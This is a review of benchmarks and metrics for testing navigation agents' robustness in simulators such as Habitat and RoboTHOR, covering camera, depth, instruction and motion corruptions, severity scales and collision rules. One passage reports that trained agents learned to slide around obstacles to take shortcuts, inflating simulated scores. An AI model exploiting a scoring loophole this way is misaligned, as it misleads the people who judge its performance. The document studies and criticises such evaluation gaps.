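# Fixed benchmarks and metrics for testing the robustness of navigation agents

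## What a navigation benchmark fixes and what a robustness claim says

A navigation agent is a program that steers a robot to a goal using the robot's sensor readings. Most of the research covered here uses a simulated robot inside a computer model of a building. A program called a simulator draws what the robot's camera would see and calculates where each movement takes it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test runs in such a simulator and the rules for scoring them. Researchers call an agent robust when its score drops little after they interfere with it, for instance by blurring its camera images or making its movements inaccurate.

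Researchers could run all of these tests on real robots, and some do. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the simulator of that name, gives reasons to start training in simulation, and they also apply to testing. A real robot runs no faster than real time and can injure people or damage itself. It ties up staff and rooms, rare situations are hard to stage, and another laboratory can hardly recreate the conditions. The rules of Habitat's yearly contest (Habitat, 2020) gave each entry 24 hours to finish 1,000 to 2,000 test runs. If 1,000 runs each lasted 500 actions, a robot taking one action a second would need almost six days.

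### One episode, from start pose to stop action

An episode is one test run, defined by a scene (the building model), a start pose (position and heading) and a goal. It ends when the agent issues its stop action or reaches the step limit. The simplest episodes are in PointNav, where the agent must reach given coordinates. Habitat's example is a goal 5 m north and 3 m west of the start.

Under the settings of Savva and colleagues, the simulator loads the building and places the robot, a cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall, at the start. The agent gets the distance and direction of the goal, but no map. It also gets a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, a depth image of the same size that gives the distance to each visible surface, or both. In the example, the goal is 5.8 m away and, if the robot faces north, 31 degrees to its left. The agent then picks one of four actions: move forward 0.25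 m, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, or stop. The simulator computes the new position, draws new images and updates the distance and direction. Habitat's *Quickstart* tutorial lets a person choose the actions with four keys and prints the goal's distance and direction after every key press.

Suppose a wall blocks the straight line to the goal and the shortest way round it is 8 m, which takes at least 32 forward moves. The agent tries a wrong corridor first, walks 10 m in all, and issues stop. The simulator then measures the remaining distance to the goal along the shortest walkable path, and the episode is a success if that distance is within 0.2 m. An agent that stood on the goal until its 500 actions ran out, without issuing stop, would fail. The success counts as 1 towards the success rate (SR), the share of episodes that end in success, and as 8/10, or 0.8, towards SPL (success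 weighted by path length), which gives a success less credit the longer its detour. Papers mostly report these two numbers, averaged over all episodes.

Even a task this small involves choices, and Savva and colleagues found that earlier papers left some of them unspecified or made them differently, and that they could change the results. One choice is whether the agent receives the goal's direction only at the start or again after every step. The two are equivalent if the agent moves perfectly, because it can keep count of its own steps, but not once it bumps into furniture. Another choice is which episodes to include. Savva and colleagues removed most episodes with a nearly straight route to the goal, which cut the share of such episodes from 37% to 10% in one collection of buildings. Without this filter, every metric was inflated.

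### Three tasks

ObjectNav is the task of finding any instance of a named object category in an unfamiliar building. An agent told to find a chair may stop at any chair, but it has to search for one and recognise it without a sensor that gives the direction to it.

Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is the task of following a route described in words. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu et al., 2017) introduced the task with a dataset called Room-to-Room (R2R). Paid online workers wrote its 21,567 instructions, which average 29 words and describe 7,189 routes averaging 10 m. The original agents jumped between panoramic photographs that were on average 2.25 m apart. A later continuous version, R2R-CE, moved the task into Habitat, where the agent has to cover the distance in small steps.

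The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) trained one agent for PointNav and another for ObjectNav, and tested both without any disturbance. The PointNav agent, which had a camera and an ideal position sensor, succeeded in 98.82% of episodes, while the ObjectNav agent, which had only a camera, succeeded in 31.05%.

### Simulators and buildings

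Habitat is fast partly because it does little physics. According to *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), it moves a cylinder over a precomputed map of the floor space where the cylinder fits, and does not simulate the robot as a body with mass. Researchers mostly load it with scans of real buildings. Gibson has 572 buildings, of which Savva and colleagues kept the 106 with the best reconstructions. Matterport3D has 90 buildings, from private houses to churches. Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues released HM3D, which has 1,000 buildings from 38 countries, in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* (2021).

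*AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) offered near photo-realistic synthetic rooms, built by 3D artists, with objects an agent can also handle. *RoboTHOR* (2020) extended this to simulated apartments, some of which have a physical counterpart with the same layout. Synthetic rooms are easy to rearrange, but they reuse a limited stock of objects. Scans capture the variety of real homes but have holes wherever the scanner missed a surface.

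A third family runs on Isaac Sim, an NVIDIA simulator that computes the robot's dynamics, so the robot can stumble or get stuck. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLN-PE, a VLN benchmark for humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots. *HumanoidVLN* (2026) covers four humanoids between 1.17 m and 1.80 m tall, and *Beyond Isolation* (2026) combines several navigation tasks and three kinds of robot on one platform.

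### The form of a robustness claim

A complete robustness claim has the form "agent A keeps its performance under disturbances D, as measured by protocol P." The protocol is everything the experimenters fix before the agent runs: the simulator and its settings, the episodes, the robot's body and sensors, the step limit, the success rule and the metrics. Abstracts tend to mention only A and some of D.

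For example, *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares seven agents and finds an ObjectNav agent called VLFM the most robust, but this claim is limited to the conditions tested. VLFM kept on average 94% of its clean score, the score without any disturbance, under a set of corruptions, which are deliberate disturbances of what the agent receives. The severity was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the episodes came from a subset of HM3D's validation buildings. *NavTrust* leaves faults in the motion itself to future work, so its results don't show how robust VLFM would be on a robot with a slipping wheel.

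The word "keeps" also needs a numerical threshold. Suppose an agent counts as robust if its retention, the corrupted score divided by the clean score, is at least 90%. The table applies this threshold to Chattopadhyay and colleagues' published results for RoboTHOR apartments. The noisy motion follows a model calibrated on a real robot, and the low light is at the highest of five severity levels.

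| Agent and disturbance | SR, clean to disturbed | SR retention | SPL, clean to disturbed | SPL retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav, camera, noisy motion | 98.82 to 96.00 | 97% | 83.13 to 67.79 | 82% |
| ObjectNav, camera, noisy motion | 31.05 to 32.51 | 105% | 14.26 to 11.26 | 79% |
| PointNav, camera, low light | 98.82 to 94.36 | 95% | 83.13 to 75.15 | 90% |
| PointNav, camera and depth, low light | 98.54 to 99.45 | 101% | 84.60 to 84.97 | 100% |
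| ObjectNav, camera, low light | 31.05 to 10.78 | 35% | 14.26 to 4.59 | 32% |

In the first row, the agent, the disturbance and the episodes stay the same, and whether the robustness claim is true depends only on the metric. With noisy motion, the PointNav agent still arrives but takes longer routes, so it is robust by success rate but not by SPL. The ObjectNav agent succeeds slightly more often with the noise than without it, while its SPL falls by a fifth.

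The low-light rows are weaker evidence on this point, since each comes from a separately trained agent. But they show why "robust to low light" means little unless the task and sensors are specified. Darkness only slightly reduces the PointNav agent's performance, presumably because its position sensor still gives it the goal's location. The ObjectNav agent, which has to recognise a television in the dark, succeeds only a third as often.

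Changing the protocol can also change how agents rank. In *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran trained VLN agents twice on the same R2R episodes. The simulator let a robot glide along an obstacle it had hit in one run and blocked the move in the other. With gliding, JanusVLN succeeded in 58.02% of episodes and StreamVLN in 57.10%. With blocking, they fell to 24.80% and 30.30%, reversing their order. The first gap, under one point on 1,839 episodes, could easily be chance, and He and colleagues call rankings across differently built agents only descriptive. The losses of 33 and 27 points are unlikely to be chance. They concluded that a benchmark should specify the contact rule rather than treat it as an implementation detail.

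### Why the field fixed its benchmarks

By 2018 there were many papers on navigation, but their results were hard to compare. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, a working group (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) found a "plethora of sometimes incompatible task definitions and evaluation protocols". Some papers ended an episode and counted it as a success as soon as the agent came near the goal, whether or not the agent had registered that it had arrived. Some tested agents in buildings they had never seen, while others tested them in the environment where they had trained for the equivalent of days or weeks.

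The group followed the example of computer vision, where shared tasks and scoring had come before rapid progress. It made seven recommendations. An agent must signal that it has finished with an explicit action, and the scoring must use its position at that moment. Distance to the goal should follow the shortest walkable path, because a goal 30 cm away may be behind a wall. SPL should be the main measure. Simulators should let agents move continuously, use metres, and come with software for moving an agent onto a real robot. The seventh recommendation was for research into how agents represent their surroundings. The group also asked authors to state which sensors an agent has and how much of the test building it has seen. It published fixed pairs of start and goal for four scene collections.

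Anderson and colleagues expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good result in complex, unseen buildings. A year later the best agent of Savva and colleagues scored 0.79 on Gibson. By then PointNav had largely converged on one definition, but ObjectNav had not. In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) pointed out that "find a chair" does not specify how close the agent must get or whether it must be looking at the chair. They recommended that an agent succeed only if it issues stop at a place it can physically occupy, close to the object's surface, with the object in view or at least viewable from there. They also recommended scanned buildings over synthetic ones, and a small set of discrete movements over control of individual motors.

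Their paper describes two contests that put the recommendations into practice but already differed in what counted as a successful stop. The Habitat contest accepted a stop if the agent could have seen the object by turning, while the RoboTHOR contest required the object to be in the camera's view. The two working-group papers established a vocabulary and some defaults, which later benchmarks have kept or changed.

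### The case for a fixed benchmark and the case against

A fixed benchmark mainly makes results comparable. Earlier studies had trained learning agents for 5 to 10 million steps, and one that stopped at 5 million found them behind SLAM, the classical method in which a robot builds a map and locates itself on it. Savva and colleagues ran both kinds of agent on the same episodes and extended training to 75 million steps. On Gibson, the learning agent with a depth sensor matched SLAM after about 10 million steps and finished with 0.79 SPL on the test buildings, against 0.51 for SLAM. Anyone with the same files can easily repeat the test, whereas with physical robots, as Anderson and colleagues noted, matching the exact set-up of a past experiment is typically impossible. Fixed episodes also help robustness tests, because when the clean and corrupted runs share their start, goal and building,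 a lower score cannot come from harder episodes.

However, a single protocol tests agents on only one sample of the world. When Anderson and colleagues released Room-to-Room, they warned that most homes in Matterport3D are spotless and often luxurious, with hardly any people or animals in them. An agent that copes with a blurred camera there may not cope in a cluttered flat. A test set can also become too easy. By 2021 an agent trained on HM3D succeeded in every episode of the Gibson test set, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested retiring it. Scores can also drop sharply outside the sample. When Wang and colleagues moved existing VLN agents from Habitat into VLN-PE, the agents' success rate fell by 34% in relative terms, even though the episodes with stairs had been left out.

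For 2020, the organisers of Habitat's own contest brought the PointNav rules closer to the conditions a real robot faces, but this broke the comparison with earlier results. They removed the ideal position sensor, added noise to sensors and movement, stopped robots from gliding along walls, and gave the robot a wider body. The wider body no longer fitted through many of the old routes, so they also had to make new episodes. The winning entry succeeded in 28% of episodes, whereas the depth agent of Savva and colleagues had reached 89% on Gibson under the earlier rules. Because the rules, agents and episodes all differ, the gap measures neither progress nor the effect of the new rules.

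The objection is sound, but it is a stronger argument against relying on a single protocol than against fixing one. An unfixed test would also be a sample of the world, and nobody could reproduce it. He and colleagues suggest a more useful remedy, which is to report results for the same agents under both contact rules and check whether the conclusion holds.

### The parts of a protocol

Checking a robustness claim means writing out D and then P, piece by piece. Recent papers still differ on nearly every item.

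1. The disturbances and their severity. *SpikingNav* (2026) still tests with the image corruptions that Chattopadhyay and colleagues published in 2021, while Jiang and colleagues assembled their own set.
2. The simulator's treatment of collisions and motion, where gliding and blocking are two of the options.
3. The scenes, the episodes and the robot's body. *Ask to Evolve* (2026) tested on 100 episodes of R2R-CE and *Successful but Unsafe* on all 1,839 of the unseen validation set, and both results carry the benchmark's name.
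4. The success rule. The default in BEHAVIOR's *point navigation task*, from Stanford, is to stop within 0.5 m of the goal, against 0.2 m in Habitat's original set-up. *What Transfers in Navigation?* (2026) also uses 0.5 m, but indoors a single collision turns the episode into a failure.
5. The path metric, usually SPL, which for ObjectNav compares the agent's route with the shortest one to the nearest instance of the object.
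6. The summary score, which turns thousands of episode results into one figure, for example the points lost or the average retention.

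## Which disturbances are tested and how severe they are

Disturbances can affect a navigation agent's camera images, depth images, instructions or movements. RobustNav (2021) disturbs camera images and movements, while NavTrust (March 2026) disturbs camera images, depth images and instructions. A suite's conclusions depend as much on the inputs it leaves intact as on the ones it disturbs. The clearest example is the two suites' conflicting conclusions about depth sensors.

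### How a corruption enters an episode

The spatter corruption imitates dirt or water drops on a camera lens. When it is applied to an agent that has only a camera, the simulator first renders a clean frame from the robot's current position at every step. A short image-processing program then draws drops over the frame, and the agent receives only this altered version. The agent chooses an action, which the simulator carries out in the unaltered building. The next frame shows the robot's new view, again with drops added. If the agent mistook a drop for a table leg and turned away, that frame shows a different part of the room.

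Several of these image alterations come from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers. A classifier's wrong answer has no effect on the next photograph, whereas a navigation agent's mistake changes what it sees next. If an agent made each decision correctly 97% of the time and failed after any mistake, it would complete 54% of routes with 20 decisions but only 12% of routes with 70. Real agents can correct a wrong turn, so this exaggerates the effect, but RobustNav also reports lower success on longer routes when the image is corrupted with spatter. It groups PointNav episodes by the length of the shortest path. Without corruption, the camera agent succeeded in at least 97% of episodes in every group. With spatter, it succeeded in 75% of episodes up to 2.28 m long, 19% of those between 2.29 and 4.39 m, and 10% of longer ones.

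A short fault does much less harm than a lasting one. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) disturbed an agent's actions rather than its images. The test forced ScaleVLN, an agent that follows R2R instructions by jumping between panoramas, to take the action it rated least likely at each of its first three steps. Its success rate fell only from 79.40% to 74.16%, while its SPL fell from 69.97 to 47.77, because the agent usually found its way back but by a longer route. Spatter on the lens stays there while the agent tries to recover, so it can keep misleading the agent.

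Many recent agents keep past images in memory, so old frames can also mislead them. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports a test that blurred a growing share of these stored images. One agent, NaVILA, succeeded in 50.00% of episodes with a clean memory, 48.51% with half of it blurred and 14.18% with nine tenths blurred. CorrectNav's success rate fell from 55.97% to 50.00% and then 35.82%. The scores move in steps of about 0.75 points, which implies roughly 134 episodes, so the small differences mean little, but the drops with nine tenths blurred are too large to be chance.

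Inconsistency between frames can also reduce success. In *FlowDec* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), NaVid, a VLN agent that works from camera video, succeeded in 27.95% of episodes when its images were heavily compressed. When an existing image-restoration network cleaned each frame separately, success fell further to 22.73%. The restored frames looked plausible individually, but a measure of the mismatch between consecutive frames rose from 0.09 to 0.36. This flicker would not matter for a classifier, but NaVid uses the image history to work out how much of the route it has covered.

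### RobustNav: faults in cameras and motors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their agents without corruptions in 60 simulated RoboTHOR apartments and tested them in 15 others, on 1,100 PointNav and 1,095 ObjectNav episodes. For each task, they trained one agent with only a camera and one with a camera and a depth sensor. The PointNav agents also had an ideal position sensor.

The suite has seven visual corruptions. Five of them come in severity levels from 1 to 5:

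- low lighting, which scales down the brightness of the image
- motion blur, which smears the image along a line
- defocus blur
- speckle noise, a random error in each pixel that grows with the pixel's brightness
- spatter

The other two are a cracked lens, with a fixed crack pattern for each apartment, and a field of view narrowed from 79 to 39.5 degrees. All seven alter only the colour image. The table gives success rates, at severity 5 for the disturbances that have levels. All four agents use the image-recognition network ResNet-18 as their first stage, and the table's second column shows how often ResNet-18 named the object in similarly corrupted ImageNet photographs.

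| Corruption | ImageNet accuracy | PointNav, camera | PointNav, camera and depth | ObjectNav, camera | ObjectNav, camera and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76 | 98.82 | 98.54 | 31.05 | 35.62 |
| Cracked lens | 57.71 | 82.07 | 95.72 | 7.21 | 24.29 |
| Narrow view | 45.44 | 42.49 | 89.08 | 9.77 | 9.86 |
| Low lighting | 35.76 | 94.36 | 99.45 | 10.78 | 21.64 |
| Spatter | 19.73 | 33.58 | 98.91 | 6.76 | 21.10 |
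| Motion blur | 10.11 | 95.72 | 99.36 | 10.59 | 20.27 |
| Defocus blur | 9.39 | 75.89 | 99.09 | 5.02 | 19.18 |
| Speckle noise | 7.79 | 67.42 | 98.73 | 9.04 | 18.63 |

The PointNav agent with only a camera loses about four points in low light and 65 points under spatter. The PointNav agent with depth loses little in either case, and only the narrow view lowers its score by more than three points. Depth helps the ObjectNav agent less, presumably because depth images are poorly suited to distinguishing a vase from a spray bottle.

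Chattopadhyay and colleagues also recorded how the agents failed. Under defocus blur, the PointNav camera agent collided with things 14.6 times per episode, compared with 2.6 without corruption. The ObjectNav camera agent was out of range of the object for 62% of its stop actions without corruption and 79% under defocus blur. When the experimenters ended the episode for it as soon as the object was in range, its success rate rose by 7 points in clean conditions and 14 points under the blur.

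Three of the suite's four motion corruptions do little damage. A constant bias changes every forward move in an episode by up to 15 cm, or every turn by up to 15 degrees. A random bias draws a new error at each step. Drift makes forward moves veer 10 degrees to one side. Under these three, the PointNav camera agent still succeeded in 93% to 96% of episodes. The fourth, motor failure, disables either the left or the right turn for the whole episode. Success fell to 20.56%, both with and without a depth sensor. The episodes were still solvable in principle, because turns are 30 degrees and eleven right turns equal one left turn. The agents had never needed to turn this way in training, and mostly did not discover it.

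Combined faults can do far more harm than their separate effects suggest. The PointNav camera agent had a success rate of 82.07% with a cracked lens alone and 95.72% with motion blur alone. If the two effects multiplied, the agent would succeed about 79% of the time with both faults, but it succeeded only 26.02% of the time. Adding random motion bias to spatter barely changed the success rate, which went from 33.58% to 33.30%. Testing one corruption at a time cannot show which pairs interact as strongly as the cracked lens and motion blur.

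### Why image classification is a poor guide

The table also shows that, for PointNav, researchers could not skip the simulator and test the agent's vision on photographs. Motion blur cuts ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 69.76% to 10.11% but lowers the PointNav camera agent's success by only three points. The narrow view is the second mildest corruption for the classifier and the second worst for the agent. Across the seven corruptions, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the camera agent's success is only 0.04. A useful proxy should correlate more strongly, even though seven corruptions are few and cropping a photograph only approximates a narrower lens.

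Even on images from the navigation environment, a disturbance's effect on an object detector can differ from its effect on a navigation agent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a detector trained on AI2-THOR images on the twelve ObjectNav categories. Its detection score fell from 62.93 to 7.96 under spatter and to 6.56 in low light, so the two were about equally severe. For the PointNav camera agent, spatter was many times worse than low light. Reaching a coordinate depends less on recognising objects than on seeing where the floor is free, and walls are still visible in a blurred image.

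Their conclusion that corruptions affect embodied and static tasks differently holds less well for the ObjectNav agent with depth. Six of the seven corruptions fall in the same order for this agent as for the ImageNet classifier, from the cracked lens down to speckle noise, and only the narrow view is out of place. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but the order makes sense. The agent can use clean depth to avoid walls, so it needs its camera mainly to recognise the target, which is close to what a classifier does.

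### NavTrust: faults in cameras, depth sensors and instructions

Jiang and colleagues tested seven published agents. Three follow instructions (ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid) and ran on subsets of R2R and of RxR, a related dataset with instructions in several languages. Four search for objects (WMNav, L3MVN, PSL and VLFM) and ran on a subset of HM3D. They set the severity of the disturbances to 0.5 for RxR and HM3D and 0.6 for R2R.

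Four of the eight camera corruptions (motion blur, defocus, spatter and low lighting) resemble RobustNav's. The others are low lighting with sensor noise, lens flare, a black disc in the middle of the image, and a black-out that replaces whole frames at random. Defocus, flare and spatter lowered success by only about 6 to 7% on average. Black-outs lowered it more for agents without a depth sensor, by 22% for NaVid, 25% for Uni-NaVid and 27% for PSL. Among agents that use depth, ETPNav lost 15% and L3MVN lost nothing. Low lighting with sensor noise was the worst corruption for agents that rely on the camera alone, lowering success by about 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL. So far this agrees with RobustNav, where depth also protected agents from bad camera images.

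Jiang and colleagues then corrupted the depth images in four ways modelled on known faults of depth cameras. Gaussian noise adds a random error to the distances. Missing data removes readings, as glass and mirrors do. Multipath imitates light that bounces off a corner before it returns to the sensor, which makes the corner seem farther away. Quantization rounds the distances coarsely. The table shows the success rates of the three ObjectNav agents that use depth.

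| Agent | Clean | Gaussian noise | Multipath | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMNav | 55 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| L3MVN | 50 | 2 | 34 | 51 |
| VLFM | 50 | 0 | 27 | 49 |

VLFM has the highest average retention of the seven agents, at 94%, but that average must cover only the camera corruptions, because VLFM falls from 50% to 0% under one depth fault and to 27% under another. It therefore ranks first under camera corruptions but last under Gaussian depth noise.

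Jiang and colleagues suggest that the effect of depth corruption depends on how an agent uses its depth readings. L3MVN and VLFM use them to map free space and obstacles, and random errors can fill these maps with false obstacles. WMNav makes its decisions from colour panoramas and uses depth only to place them in space. The explanation fits these three agents better than it fits ETPNav, which chooses its next waypoints from depth alone, yet Gaussian noise lowered its success rate on RxR only from 56% to 53%. Missing data lowered that rate further, to 37%, and quantization lowered the agent's success rate on R2R from 65% to 48%.

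An instruction is corrupted only once, before the first step, but the agent uses the altered text throughout the episode. Writing important words in capitals changed success on RxR by at most 2%. Replacing half of the supposedly unimportant words with a placeholder lowered success by 12% for NaVid, 21% for Uni-NaVid and 28% for ETPNav. Jiang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the instructions in four styles. The friendly and novice versions lowered success by 13% to 33%, and the professional and formal ones by 22% to 40%, with the largest drops for ETPNav in both cases. Some of this loss could come from rewrites that made a landmark or turn unclear, which would have confused a person too. Placing misleading phrases before the instruction lowered success by roughly 10% to 30%.

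Uncorrupted instructions in another language lowered Uni-NaVid's success rate more than most of these corruptions did. The agent succeeded in 59% of episodes with American English instructions, 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which had multilingual training, stayed between 54% and 60%.

### Depth as a protection and depth as a weakness

RobustNav and NavTrust reach different conclusions about depth sensors because only NavTrust corrupted the depth data. In RobustNav, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that a clean depth sensor helps an agent resist corruption, since an agent with a spattered camera could still rely on perfect distance readings. In NavTrust, Jiang and colleagues found that agents often fail catastrophically when depth degrades. The claim that agents with depth sensors are robust therefore holds only for faults that don't affect the depth sensor.

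Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in the RobustNav supplement. They wanted to separate the contributions of the two sensors, and they say it is unclear how, for example, a jerky movement should alter a depth image. They also ran a small test with a noise model made for a real family of depth cameras. The success rate of the PointNav agent with depth fell from 98.54% to 85.26% with noisy depth and a clean camera image, to 77.89% when low light was added, and to 75.07% when speckle noise was added instead of low light.

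The agent with no depth sensor reached 98.82% with a clean camera and 94.36% in low light, outperforming the agent with noisy depth in both conditions. Noisy depth helped only under speckle noise, where the agent with depth reached 75.07% and the one without reached 67.42%. The two agents were trained separately, which may account for a point or two but hardly for gaps of 14 and 16 points. The agent with depth had learned to rely on readings that were always exact, and it kept relying on them when they became noisy.

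A stronger agent showed the same pattern. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Occupancy Anticipation, the winner of Habitat's 2020 contest, on Gibson's validation buildings. With perfect depth, spatter on the camera did not reduce the success rate, which was 92.5% without it and 94.8% with it. But under the contest's conditions, with noise in the sensors and in the motion, replacing the usual camera noise with spatter lowered success by 24 points, from 65.9% to 41.6%. The two tests differ in more than depth noise, so the drop can't be attributed to noisy depth alone.

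### Agents without a position sensor

A perfect position sensor can hide an agent's weaknesses. RobustNav's PointNav agents coped well with drift and biased steps, but they received the correct distance and direction to the goal after every faulty step. *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents* (Rajič, 2022) tested two agents from Habitat's 2021 contest that did not receive this information. They estimate their own movement by comparing successive images, a method called visual odometry.

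Rajič used eight camera corruptions, a noise model for depth and several changes to the robot's motion noise. These made up 42 configurations: 17 with only visual corruptions, 5 with only motion corruptions and 20 with both. One agent, VO2021, was reasonably robust to low lighting, motion blur, defocus blur and speckle noise, which Rajič credits to an odometry module that its designers built to be robust. The other agent, from the team UCU MLab, did worse than a simple baseline under moderate and severe speckle noise.

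All the agents failed under four disturbances: colour jitter, a narrower field of view, random shifts of the image and doubled motion noise. Random shifts are especially hard for visual odometry because a shifted image looks much like the view after a small turn. The failure under doubled motion noise suggests that motion faults had only a mild effect in RobustNav largely because of the position sensor. This is an inference rather than a controlled comparison, since the two results come from different agents and simulators.

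Rajič also included one configuration that removed the noise from the camera images. This counts as a corruption because images in the contest are normally noisy, and whether a change is a corruption depends on what the agent saw in training.

None of NavTrust's corruptions gives the robot a false position, and the benchmark includes wheel slip and vibration only through their visible effects, such as a blurred image. This keeps the suite independent of any particular simulator.

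### Newer tests of instruction-following agents

Other recent studies have tested VLN agents on their own sets of corruptions. In the largest, Zhang and Chen ran NaVid under twelve image corruptions on all 1,839 unseen R2R-CE episodes and 3,669 episodes of RxR-CE, the continuous version of RxR. On R2R-CE, the agent succeeded in 41.40% of episodes with clean images. Fog reduced the success rate the most, to 17.29%, followed by reduced contrast, shot noise, snow and Gaussian noise, which all reduced it to between 20% and 22%. Extra brightness reduced it the least, to 34.48%.

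Fog and snow are odd choices for indoor scenes because an indoor robot seldom meets either. They come from a standard list of corruptions made for photographs. Zhang and Chen suggest that fog and snow affect NaVid because its training images included changes of lighting but no weather. This is plausible, but the top-ranked corruption still matters little in a flat.

The choice of corruptions also affects the reported average. On R2R-CE, NaVid keeps an average of 62% of its clean success rate across all twelve corruptions. Zhang and Chen used six of the most damaging ones for their main comparison, and across those NaVid keeps 52%.

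*What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests disturbances that a walking robot causes or encounters. Changes in lighting and camera height lowered scores by around 10%. Motion blur cut StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3%, and an oscillating viewpoint, like that of a swaying robot, cut it to 20.1%. JanusVLN's SPL fell from 56.8 to 4.2 under motion blur. The paper's own agent, StereoNav, lost only 8% of its score at the strongest blur. StereoNav has two cameras, but it also receives the goal's approximate location, which the other two agents must infer from the instruction. This extra input may explain part of its robustness, as with RobustNav's depth sensor.

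The most damaging corruption differs between agents. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) applies five of RobustNav's corruption types to HAMT, an agent for the original R2R. HAMT performed best under low lighting and worst under speckle noise. Among the same five types, RobustNav's PointNav camera agent performed worst under spatter and its ObjectNav camera agent under defocus blur.

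### What a severity number means

RobustNav grades severity in whole steps from 1 to 5, and NavTrust grades it continuously from 0 to 1. The two scales can't be converted into each other, for example by treating 0.5 as about level 3, because the numbers are settings of different programs. For low lighting, RobustNav dims the whole image, while NavTrust lays a gradient over it, so some parts stay brighter than others. For blur, RobustNav blurs along a line to imitate motion, while NavTrust blurs the image and then blends the result with the original. For a black-out, severity is the chance that a frame disappears rather than the degree of damage to it.

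Severity scales can differ widely between benchmarks, as the results for spatter show. In NavTrust, spatter is among the mild corruptions that reduce performance by 6 to 7% on average. In RobustNav, it is the worst visual corruption for the PointNav camera agent, even at level 3. Some of the difference surely comes from the agents, but the published numbers are not enough to determine how much.

Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions, even within RobustNav. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' repeated runs, the PointNav camera agent fell from 94.63% at level 3 to 75.83% at level 5 under defocus blur, and from 89.23% to 66.70% under speckle noise. Under motion blur it fell only from 98.82% to 96.15%. Under spatter it was already down to 38.40% at level 3, and it fell to 34.64% at level 5. Spatter at level 3 is far worse for this agent than any other corruption that has levels is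 at level 5. A statement such as "robust up to severity 3" is therefore meaningful only if it names the corruption.

The next table follows one corruption, motion blur, through three of the studies.

| Study | Agent and task | Success rate, clean to blurred | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | PointNav, camera | 98.82 to 95.72 | 97% |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | ObjectNav, camera | 31.05 to 10.59 | 34% |
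| Zhang and Chen | NaVid, R2R-CE | 41.40 to 26.64 | 64% |
| Zhang and Chen | NaVid, RxR-CE | 45.65 to 42.27 | 93% |
| Wang, Fang and colleagues | StreamVLN, R2R-CE | 57.0 to 35.3 | 62% |

The teams that tested NaVid and StreamVLN may have blurred their images by different amounts, so similar results on R2R-CE don't necessarily mean the two agents are similarly sensitive to blur. The two NaVid rows are a fairer comparison because they share an agent and a study, but retention still differs by dataset, at 64% on one and 93% on the other.

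Severity should ideally be given in physical units. A reader cannot tell from a severity of 0.5 how many centimetres of error the depth noise adds, and so cannot check it against a real sensor's data sheet. RobustNav already gives its motion corruptions in centimetres and degrees, and its narrow view in degrees. For faults without such units, testing at several severities partly makes up for the lack. From a single score, a reader cannot tell whether the setting falls on a flat part of the curve, as it does for spatter between levels 3 and 5, or just before a steep drop.

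## How the simulator handles collisions and motion

Sooner or later an agent orders a forward step that would end inside a wall or a table, and the simulator needs a rule for that case. Benchmarks use four:

- Block the step. The robot stays where it is, and the agent has used up one action.
- Slide the robot. It keeps the part of the movement that runs along the wall and loses the part that runs into it.
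- End the episode as a failure, either at the first hard collision or after a set number of them.
- Compute the contact forces. The robot may then bounce off, get stuck or fall over.

Habitat can handle collisions by sliding or blocking. According to *Successful but Unsafe*, when a forward step would end outside the simulator's map of free floor, sliding moves the endpoint back to the map's edge, while blocking rejects the step. Turns can't cause a collision because the agent is modeled as a cylinder, which takes up the same space whichever way it faces.

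### How sliding turns a blocked path into a shortcut

Suppose the robot is a point standing against the south side of a wall that runs from west to east. It faces 30 degrees east of north, so its heading is 60 degrees from the wall. A doorway begins 1 m to the east. The goal is in the next room, 2 m from the doorway's near edge along the same heading, so the shortest walkable path is 3 m.

With sliding, each forward step of 0.25 m moves the robot 0.25 × cos 60°, or 0.125 m, along the wall. After eight steps it reaches the doorway, and after eight more it reaches the goal. An agent can therefore succeed by ordering sixteen forward steps and then stop, without detecting the wall or the doorway. Its path is 3 m long, and its SPL is 1, the maximum.

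With blocking, the same sixteen steps leave the robot at the start, 3 m from the goal, and the episode scores 0. To succeed, the agent must see that the way is blocked and find the opening. It must turn right 60 degrees, walk 1 m, turn back and walk 2 m, which takes 24 moves instead of 16 if each turn is 10 degrees. SPL ignores turns, so this agent also scores 1, with no extra credit for seeing the obstacle and finding the opening.

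*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) found that trained agents learned on their own to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles, which made simulated scores a poor guide to a real robot's performance.

### Which rule experimenters use

Sliding comes from video games, where it makes a character easier to steer. Batra and colleagues list AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson's simulator among those that had it on by default, and they turned it off in the ObjectNav settings they recommended for Habitat. Habitat still enables sliding by default, and newer simulators also include it. For example, *Image2Sim* (2026) rejects steps that would put the robot inside an obstacle but supports sliding along the obstacle's boundary.

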